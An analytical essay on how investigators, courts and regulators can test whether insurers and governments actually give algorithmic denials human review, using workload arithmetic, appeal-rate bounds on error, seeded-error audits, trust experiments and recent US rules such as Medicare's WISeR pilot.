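Investigators have more ways to get information from a public body than from a private insurer. Freedom-of-information requests work only against public bodies, and the requester has to know roughly what to ask for. An ombudsman can ask for everything on a subject, though officials may hold documents back, as they did over Robodebt. Tribunals make an agency justify its figure in at least one case, but the public may never learn of the ruling.

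Legislators can compare companies. *Refusal of Recovery* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024) draws on more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, including data that regulators had never received. The inquiry began in spring 2023, according to the American Academy of Audiology's *AI and Algorithms Behind Surge in Medicare Advantage Care Denials*. All three insurers insisted that a person had to make every final denial. In July 2026, two subcommittee members, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, returned to this point in a letter to UnitedHealthcare (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). According to their letter, subcommittee staff had documented ways in which employees "may have been pressured" to follow the computer's recommendations, which stops short of a finding that managers did pressure them. The letter asks for newer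 records but, unlike a subpoena, does not compel the company to provide them.

Discovery can reveal more about a single company, but only through documents relevant to the legal claims. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) repeats the rule that plaintiffs may not conduct "fishing expeditions". A search can also miss relevant evidence. UnitedHealth Group applied 22 sets of search terms to the files of 16 employees and found more than 50,000 documents, or 37,749 after removing duplicates. That search would have missed an important email held only in another employee's files, and the company says that thousands of people took part in decisions to end coverage.

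The process is also slow. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the two sides until March 2027 to finish collecting facts and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began. The court has since moved at least one of the earlier deadlines, so the later ones may slip too.

Plaintiffs must also show that the software handled their own claims, which often only the insurer knows. Three of the six people suing Cigna could not show this. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (2025) quotes the lawyer Henry Norwood on the notice that Cigna says it sends after every PxDx denial. The lack of a notice helped Cigna defeat those three plaintiffs, but a patient who received one could use it as proof. Norwood said neither side in the UnitedHealth case has a comparable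 notice to rely on.

### What a workload can prove

The simplest test of human review needs only two numbers, the decisions made and the hours available to make them. The Cigna records showed 300,000 denials in two months at an average of 1.2 seconds each:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

One doctor working eight hours a day could have finished all of them in 12 and a half days.

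Cigna disputes the 1.2 seconds, and outsiders do not know how the company measured it. A second calculation does without it. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, a period with about 40 working days:

40 days × 8 hours × 3,600 seconds ÷ 121,000 = 9.5 seconds

This is the most time the doctor could have averaged per claim, assuming no breaks, meetings or other work. If the doctor had worked 12 hours a day for all 59 days, the maximum would still be only 21 seconds. In ordinary working hours, the colleague with more than 80,000 denials had at most 14.4 seconds per claim, and the one with more than 63,000 had at most 18.3. At that pace, the three doctors could have read the patients' medical records in at most a small fraction of cases.

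The two calculations are compatible. At 1.2 seconds each, the doctor could have issued two months' worth of denials, 121,000 in all, in about 40 hours, or one working week. The second calculation is stronger evidence because it depends only on the count. It would be wrong if the count measured something else, for example if it included claims that colleagues had reviewed under the doctor's name. Former Cigna doctors said it was a count of denials.

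The same arithmetic can show how many reviewers it would take to keep a promise of human review. If each of the 300,000 denials had received five minutes of review, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or 78 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, who helped develop PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

In their letter, the senators asked for the figures needed to do this calculation for UnitedHealthcare: how many employees and contractors evaluate post-acute care requests, how many of them are physicians, and how many requests the company received and denied each year.

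Workload figures can prove that a review was nominal, but not that it was genuine. An officer in Robodebt's interim process could have spent an hour on a file without finding the person's fortnightly pay, because the file did not contain the employer's payroll records.

### What appeals can prove

The overturn rate and the share of denials appealed together set limits on the error rate, though the overturn rate doesn't measure it directly. The complaint against UnitedHealth, as Potter summarises it, alleges that patients appealed about 0.2 percent of denials and won about 90 percent of those appeals. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals.

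Suppose every reversal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal upheld a correct denial. Then 180 denials were wrong and 20 were right, and nobody has re-examined the other 99,800. The error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 percent, if all of those were correct, to 99.98 percent, if all were wrong.

For any share appealed, *a*, and any share of appeals reversed, *r*, the limits are:

- lowest possible error rate = *a* × *r*
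- highest possible error rate = 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*)

The gap between the two limits is always 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed, so a higher overturn rate raises both equally.

| Denials | Appealed | Reversed | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth, as the complaint alleges | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 (rounded) | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |
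| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Nursing home admissions in Medicare Advantage, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |

The figures for 2024 and for traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The nursing home figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). They cover 19 companies with about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members, according to a summary by PALTmed (2026), an association for post-acute and long-term care medicine.

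The lower limit is more useful. Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. If patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials and won 80.7 percent of the appeals, insurers reversed about 380,000 denials. A large number of people therefore waited for care, whether or not the denials nobody appealed were correct.

If we assume that the people who did not appeal had, on the whole, no stronger cases than those who did, the upper limit on the error rate for all denials in 2024 falls to 80.7 percent. The assumption seems plausible, since a doctor who thinks a denial is plainly wrong has more reason to help fight it. But it may not hold everywhere, because people also give up for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. A patient may be too ill to deal with the paperwork or have no relative to help. If the bill is small, paying it may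 take less effort than an appeal. Ron Howrigon, the former Cigna executive, said insurers know when "patients will grumble but still write a check".

The differences between insurers also suggest that the decision to appeal depends on more than the quality of the denial. KFF reports that members or their doctors appealed 1.6 percent of denials at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, and 19.9 percent at CVS Health. The share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51 percent at Kaiser to 95.5 percent at Centene, so no single national percentage can describe denials at every insurer.

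A reversal on appeal does not always mean that the first reviewer misjudged the evidence. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. In that case, the reviewer may have judged the available evidence correctly, but the insurer still refused care without the information it needed. A failed appeal does not prove that the first review was sound, either. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer itself hears the first appeal. A second doctor can also repeat the first one's mistake, as happened to Nick van Terheyden at Cigna.

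UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 percent of the denials of nursing home admission that patients or providers appealed, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Either the company made many mistakes in those cases, or it decided them without the necessary records, or it tends to give way when anyone objects. Each possibility counts against the first review as a safeguard. In a passage quoted in the American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, the inspector general cautiously described the overall reversal rate of 95 percent as a sign that insurers had refused some members necessary care and as a reason for "concerns about denials that were not appealed".

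The 99.7 percent figure concerns requests for admission in June 2024, and naviHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for such requests in May 2023. It would therefore be wrong to read the figure as the tool's error rate.

### Comparing denial rates

Who appeals does not affect a comparison of denial rates, because it includes every request. In June 2024, the 19 companies' denial rates for nursing home admission requests ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent. The American Hospital Association reports that naviHealth processed half of the requests and denied 14 percent of those, while insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11 percent and other contractors denied 9 percent.

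The senators' letter also gives UnitedHealth's rate for nursing homes alone, which more than doubled in the two years after the parent company bought naviHealth. The rate was 12.6 percent in 2022 and 12.9 percent in June 2024. The increase therefore did not come only from rehabilitation hospitals and other places where nobody used nH Predict, a possibility that the subcommittee's overall figure for post-acute care had left open. This does not show that the tool caused the increase, since naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures.

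A high denial rate may point to a problem without showing what it is. UnitedHealthcare refused 66 percent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with an average of 41 percent at 16 smaller insurers, but naviHealth has sworn that it does not use nH Predict for that kind of care. Insurers also require approval for different services. In 2024, UnitedHealth had among the fewest requests per member and the highest overall denial rate, 12.8 percent. When an insurer stops requiring approval for routine care, a larger share of the remaining requests will be doubtful, so its denial rate can rise even if its reviewers decide cases as they did before.

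### When the reviewer agrees with the computer

Organisations can easily count how often reviewers accept the computer's result, but a high rate of agreement can come from either a good tool or a passive reviewer. In this invented example, two offices each process 1,000 results.

| | Good tool, attentive reviewer | Poor tool, passive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results from the computer | 20 | 200 |
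| Wrong results the reviewer corrects | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement rate | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong decisions that take effect | 0 | 180 |

An office that reports only the 98 percent figure gives no evidence about its reviewers. Setting a target for overrides would not help much, because staff could meet it by changing correct results.

A supervisor could tell the two offices apart by seeding errors, which means adding results known to be wrong to the reviewer's ordinary work and stopping them before they affect anyone. A reviewer who catches half of all errors has one chance in 1,024 of missing ten in a row. The supervisor has to choose the errors with care, because even an attentive reviewer can miss an error for lack of information. For PxDx, one test case could be a bill with the wrong diagnosis code for a patient whose medical record contains a diagnosis that Cigna covers. A doctor who sees only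 the codes will always miss it. Another test case could contain a mistake visible on the doctor's screen. A doctor who misses both is not paying attention, while one who misses only the first lacks information.

In a blind second review, another qualified person decides a sample of the same cases without seeing the computer's result or the first reviewer's decision. If the second person were always right, a check of 100 results that the first reviewer had accepted would find no errors in the good office and about 18 in the poor one. But doctors disagree about borderline patients, so the test must also measure how often two blind reviewers differ. The blind reviewers should preferably come from outside the organisation, because colleagues may share its reasons for refusing.

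Computer logs are cheaper and can cover every case. If a complete log shows that a doctor never opened a file, the doctor did not read it in that system. A doctor who opened the file may still have paid no attention to it, especially if staff know that managers check the logs. Michigan's MiDAS logs had the same limit.

Seeded errors can test only future reviews. For a dispute about denials in 2022, investigators have to rely on old logs or ask new reviewers to decide old cases. UnitedHealth has agreed or offered to give the plaintiffs a sample of administrative records from the wider group of patients. If those records are complete enough, independent doctors could decide when each patient stopped needing daily skilled care, without seeing nH Predict's estimate or the date coverage ended. The plaintiffs could then check whether UnitedHealth ended coverage closer to the doctors' dates or to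 nH Predict's.

All these tests work only if the auditor knows what the reviewer was supposed to decide. Quality checks on Australia's jobseeker cancellations missed the unlawful step because the agencies had assumed it was lawful.

### Denials that are fast and correct

Defenders of automation can fairly object that a fast denial can still be correct. A computer can spot a duplicate bill in a fraction of a second, and a doctor who studied it for ten minutes would reach the same answer. Muney defended PxDx on similar grounds. Frequent denials can also be justified. Traditional Medicare refused 22.9 percent of requests for prior authorisation in 2024, about three times the rate in Medicare Advantage, but it requires approval for only a few services, including operations that may be cosmetic, such as eyelid surgery. In 2022 fewer than three in ten appeals against its denials succeeded.

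The workload calculation does not answer this objection because it measures the review, not the result. An insurer that promised a doctor would decide can break that promise even if its denials are correct. Whether patients lost money or care they were entitled to is a separate question that depends on the kind of decision. A match between two codes is enough to establish whether a bill is a duplicate, but not whether van Terheyden needed his blood test.

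Small error rates also matter at this scale. If 95 percent of Cigna's 300,000 denials over two months had been correct, 15,000 would still have been wrong.

An insurer that believes its fast denials are correct could test this by choosing 400 at random from all of them, appealed or not, and having independent doctors decide them from the full medical records. The error rate found would normally be within about five percentage points of the true rate, provided that the doctors judged correctly. At half an hour per file, the work would take 200 hours, or 25 working days for one doctor. Muney called manual review of every rejection an "administrative hassle", but that objection is much weaker for a sample of this size.

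## What the exposures did to law and public trust

Governments and insurers promise human review partly to reassure people. Experiments show that the promise can raise trust, but the effect varies with the service, the country and the stage at which a person gets involved. The exposures had clearer effects on law. Several new American rules require a clinician to review an insurer's denials, though it is disputed whether they fix the problem of review in name only or just repeat the promise.

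### Experiments on the promise

In an early test in Japan in 2021, the researcher N. Aoki asked people about nursing care plans prepared with the help of AI, and assured some of them that a human was still in the decision loop. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, a review of research on trust in public-sector AI, reports that a larger share of those given the assurance trusted the AI-assisted plan more than one made without AI. Explaining why the government wanted to use AI made no clear difference. Aoki measured trust before anyone had used the system, so the result applies to promises made at launch. The review warns that the assurance may raise trust "even if this human has little to no effect on the decisional outcome".

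Human involvement mattered less than accuracy and cost to participants in a British experiment. *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports that 2,143 people chose between pairs of systems for issuing visas or parking permits, in which an administrator's share of the decision ranged from none to 75 percent. The largest human share made a system more popular for visas, and for parking permits when officials had little discretion. When officials had wide discretion, respondents preferred to limit the human share to 25 percent. Adding people generally did little to make up for a system's other faults, such as inaccuracy. A right of appeal also made systems more acceptable.

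In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) studied the people most affected by welfare systems. They ran three experiments with 3,249 people in the US and UK. In the UK experiment, 1,462 people compared public servants with an AI program that was up to three weeks faster but wrongly rejected up to 20 percent more claims. Some participants were told that rejected claimants could appeal to a human. They believed this, but were not measurably more willing to let AI decide. The estimated effect was 0.03 and could be zero (95 percent confidence interval −0.01 to 0.07).

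This does not contradict Aoki's result, because Aoki tested an assurance that a person would take part in the decision, while the British experiment tested an assurance of review if someone objected. People may value a check before the decision more than a chance to complain afterwards, but the experiments also differed in country, service and the question asked.

Benefit claimants were warier of AI than non-claimants. On a scale from 0 (a public servant) to 100 (the AI program), their answers averaged 5.7 points lower in Britain and 5.9 points lower in a representative American sample. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A minister who relies on general opinion polls may therefore underestimate how strongly claimants object.

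Human involvement can make a decision less acceptable. *Power in the Loop*, a conference paper on China's COVID-19 Health Code, examined quarantine decisions about people who were confident that they posed no risk. Respondents were less likely to call a decision reasonable when officials had taken part than when a computer had made it alone. Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration were more likely than others to prefer the computer, possibly because they expected officials to discriminate. The result comes from an authoritarian state, but Dutch officials also singled out benefit applicants by nationality on their own, without using the risk model.

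None of these experiments promised people a reviewer and then revealed that the reviewer had approved cases unread, so they do not show how such a discovery affects trust. Two other studies come closer. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment on taxes, welfare and bail, found lower trust in government when participants learned that people might be unable to fully contest an AI system's decisions. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* reviews sentencing experiments in which people blamed judges more for mistakes they made after using AI advice. The public might be even harsher on a reviewer who only appeared to decide, since those judges had still made the decisions themselves.

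### Trust after a scandal

The effect of the scandals themselves on trust is harder to isolate in general surveys, because other events may also have changed opinion. The Dutch cabinet resigned during the pandemic, which was changing opinions of government for many other reasons. Australia stopped averaging a few months before the pandemic, and the Royal Commission began its work after a change of government. Americans' views of health insurers also reflect rising premiums and the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024, which drew national attention to claim denials.

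Comparing affected people with others would help separate the scandal's effect on trust from other causes. In an invented example, trust in a benefits agency falls from 50 to 38 percent among recipients and from 52 to 46 percent among everyone else. Both groups lived through the same pandemic and election, so the six points that both lost probably have a common cause. The recipients' additional six-point loss is a better estimate of the scandal's effect on them than their full 12-point loss. That estimate would be too low if news of the scandal had also reduced trust among people who had never claimed a benefit.

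The gap that Dong and colleagues found between claimants and non-claimants cannot replace such a comparison, because claimants may always have been warier. The researchers cite evidence that people who lose trust in one agency's AI also lose trust in AI elsewhere in government. They also warn that eligible people may stop applying for benefits for fear of being falsely accused of fraud.

Most of the Dutch parents who sought further compensation chose the foundation over the faster online service. This is weak evidence that they distrust standardised decisions, since they may also hope for more money or want someone to listen.

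### What courts and regulators could act on

A decision was rarely unlawful just because no person had reviewed it or someone had reviewed it in name only. Only some of the legal grounds required a person to be involved at all.

| Dispute | Main legal ground | Would a correct decision by a computer alone break the same rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The debts had no proper basis in statute | No |
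| Dutch data protection fines | The tax authority processed personal data unlawfully | No |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Claimants lacked fair notice and a hearing, and state law required "representatives" to examine claims | Yes, under the state law |
| UnitedHealth | The insurer allegedly broke a written promise that staff and physicians would decide | Yes, if the plaintiffs' reading of the promise is right |
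| Cigna | The insurer allegedly breached its duty to plan members and California's rule on who may refuse care | Yes, if the judge's early reading of the plans and the rule holds |

The two insurance cases are still undecided. In the last three disputes, the requirement for a human reviewer came from a particular statute or plan document. None of these courts recognised a right to a human reviewer that exists independently of any law or contract. This matters most for the claims against UnitedHealth, which depend on the contract, because an insurer that loses such a case could remove the promise from the next year's documents unless a law requires the reviewer anyway.

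Article 22 of the GDPR is the closest to a general right to human review, because it does not depend on an organisation's promise. But it did not help the Dutch parents, because the regulator accepted that the risk model fell outside Article 22 as a result of the officials' checks.

*Believing or doubting*, an article from the French data protection authority, CNIL, describes the European court's SCHUFA ruling on credit scores as finding that bank employees' involvement was not meaningful because they never contested the score. This stricter reading goes further than the judgment, which did not examine what bank employees did. If courts adopt CNIL's reading, they could treat nominal review as no review at all. Parents in a case like the Dutch one could then argue that the law had prohibited the decision from the start.

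### New rules for health insurers

The US government proposed its rule on Medicare Advantage denials in December 2022, before journalists reported on Cigna's doctors or anyone sued UnitedHealth, so those exposures did not cause it. The rule requires a clinician's review and makes insurers judge medical necessity from the patient's individual circumstances. In February 2024, a month after the rule took effect, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that they may use tools like nH Predict to predict the length of a stay, but that the prediction alone cannot justify ending post-acute care.

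California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves denials for clinicians, bars a tool from basing its decision solely on data about a group of patients, and lets state regulators inspect the tool. The ban on group data seems to fit nH Predict, but the federal Medicare Act prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage in this way. State insurance laws also generally do not cover employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

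The state laws that followed in 2025 and 2026 have the same limits, and many of them forbid only denials based on software alone.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

In January 2026 the federal government made its own promise of clinician review. Traditional Medicare had rarely required doctors to seek approval before treating patients. The WISeR pilot (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) introduced that requirement for more than a dozen kinds of treatment in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private companies assess the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a human clinician must review every denial.

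CMS has reasons for tighter checks. It says the selected treatments are vulnerable to fraud and waste. Medicare also normally pays doctors for each service, which can reward unnecessary care. But CMS pays the companies a share of the money Medicare saves, so they earn more when Medicare pays for less.

To limit this incentive, CMS pays a company nothing for a denial that a patient overturns on appeal, and pays it less if it scores low on timeliness and accuracy. The digital rights group EFF sued CMS, obtained about 1,000 pages of records, and found that low scores reduce a company's pay by only 5 to 10 percent. Appeals are also a weak deterrent. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that a doctor whose request is denied can appeal only after performing the treatment and submitting a claim, so someone must first risk an unpaid bill.

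In an invented example of this incentive, a company earns $100 for each denial that stands. If it carelessly refuses 100 requests and loses five on appeal, it earns $9,500, or $8,550 after a 10 percent penalty for poor quality. A company whose clinicians read more carefully and refuse only 70 of the same requests earns at most $7,000, even with a perfect score. CMS can also withhold payments from a company that performs badly. It threatened to do so in Ohio in February, but because an online portal was late, not because of the quality of clinicians' reviews.

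The early problems were mostly delays and missing explanations. In February CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. CMS also learned that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. In March CMS questioned "denial patterns" at Virtix, in Washington, and noted that some of its letters were blank or incomplete. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous".

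In Texas, about 62 percent of requests were approved initially, and the rate rose to 84 percent after a physician reviewed the rest, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, which cites The Washington Post. Physicians therefore approved about 58 percent of the requests that had failed at first. If these were the reviews that CMS requires before a denial, the physicians were doing much more than signing off on the software's results. If a clinician had already agreed to those denials and the approvals came from a second review, the figures cast doubt on the first clinician's review. In either case, some approvals may have come only after the patient's doctor sent missing records.

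The records also allow a rough estimate of the staff needed to keep the promise. Two of the companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. At five minutes each, 20,000 reviews would take about 1,670 hours, or four clinicians working full time over that period. At half an hour each, they would take 21 clinicians. The companies could therefore staff real reviews, but EFF does not report how many clinicians they used or how long each review took.

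Clinician review cannot help patients whose doctors never submit a request. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study of health records comparing the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15 percent fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected, and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other treatments studied. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Some of the drop may come from denials or delays, and some from doctors who decided that a request was not worth the effort. Hannah Neprash, the study's lead author, said the researchers could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

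The pilot's future is uncertain. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. It also found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress first. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December.

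### Whether the laws fix the fault

Critics argue that laws requiring a reviewer mostly restate the promise of human review and can make a faulty tool look safe. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which human involvement made people more willing to use automated decisions but reduced the decisions' accuracy. Reviewers could have the same effects in insurance.

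Past experience also supports the critics. California's older rule did not stop the practices at Cigna, nor did Michigan's requirement for "representatives" stop those in MiDAS. The high reversal rate for nursing home refusals in June 2024 came five months after the Medicare Advantage rule took effect. Even if new documents explain some of those reversals, the rate does not suggest that the required reviews were catching most mistakes.

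Defenders of the laws can answer that a rule may be useful even if it does not prevent the first violation. A patient often cannot prove that a denial was medically wrong, but may be able to prove that no clinician considered the case. The lawsuit against Cigna survived partly on the basis of California's older rule, and has since given the patients' lawyers access to the company's internal records. A statute also prevents insurers from avoiding such suits by removing the promise of review from their contracts.

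The evidence that these laws help expose nominal review is stronger than the evidence that they prevent it. To prevent it, regulators would need rules they can check before a patient sues. Even under Arizona's requirement to "individually review" each denial, a medical director could open each file for a few seconds and claim to have complied. Legislators could require insurers to publish how many denials each reviewer signs, how long reviewers spend on them and how often they reject the software's result. Much of this would cost little to collect, since Cigna was already counting its doctors' cases every month. CMS could require the same disclosures in WISeR without a new law, because the companies already have to report data on their decisions.
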